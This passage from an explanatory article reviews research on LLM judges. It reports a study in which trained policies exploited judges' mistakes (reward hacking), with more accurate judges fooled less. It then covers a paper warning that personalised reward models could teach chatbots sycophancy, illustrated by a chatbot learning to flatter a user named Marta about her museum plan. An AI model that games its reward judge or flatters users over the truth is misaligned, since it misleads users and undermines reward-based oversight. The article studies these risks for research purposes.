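Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. Size alone was a poor predictor, since the three largest judges ended up between 37% and 85%.

Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance contradict another possible explanation, that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon the policy exploits the judge. In one, the pair with the larger gap reached the point where the judge was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. But with only 12 combinations, the study couldn't formally separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's own ability.

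The rates don't carry over to the default judge, because these judges answered with a single word and no chain of thought, and the tasks had correct answers. The study also has only one human author, and an AI model did all the computations and drafted the text under his direction. If its finding about ability did carry over, it would count against untuned judges of user preference, which are much less accurate to begin with. But part of that low accuracy comes from disagreement between users, and it isn't clear how a policy would exploit that disagreement.

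### Rewarding what the user wants to hear

SynthesizeMe measured only how well judges and reward models predict users' choices. Ryan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on their judge's verdicts, so the paper doesn't show whether its five-point gain over the default judge on Arena would lead to better replies.

Chatbots already tend towards sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Ryan and colleagues expect training on personalised rewards to make this worse, since a model fitted to one user's choices learns what that user most wants to hear. They add that people may more readily see human qualities in a chatbot that talks the way they do.

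They ran no experiment on this, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose Marta shows a chatbot her plan to visit five museums in one day. One reply calls the plan wonderful, and another points out that two of the museums will be closed. If Marta usually picks praise, an accurate personalised judge will predict that choice, and a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to flatter her. This differs from the reward hacking in the experiments above, where the policies exploited the judges' mistakes. Here the judge predicts Marta's choice correctly, so a more accurate judge would reward the flattery more reliably.

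Ryan and colleagues suggest that developers could check personalised replies against fixed ethical rules and let users read and correct what the system has inferred about them. A persona written in plain words is easier for users to read and correct than a list of numbers. If Marta's persona included a line about her liking to hear her plans praised, she could delete it.
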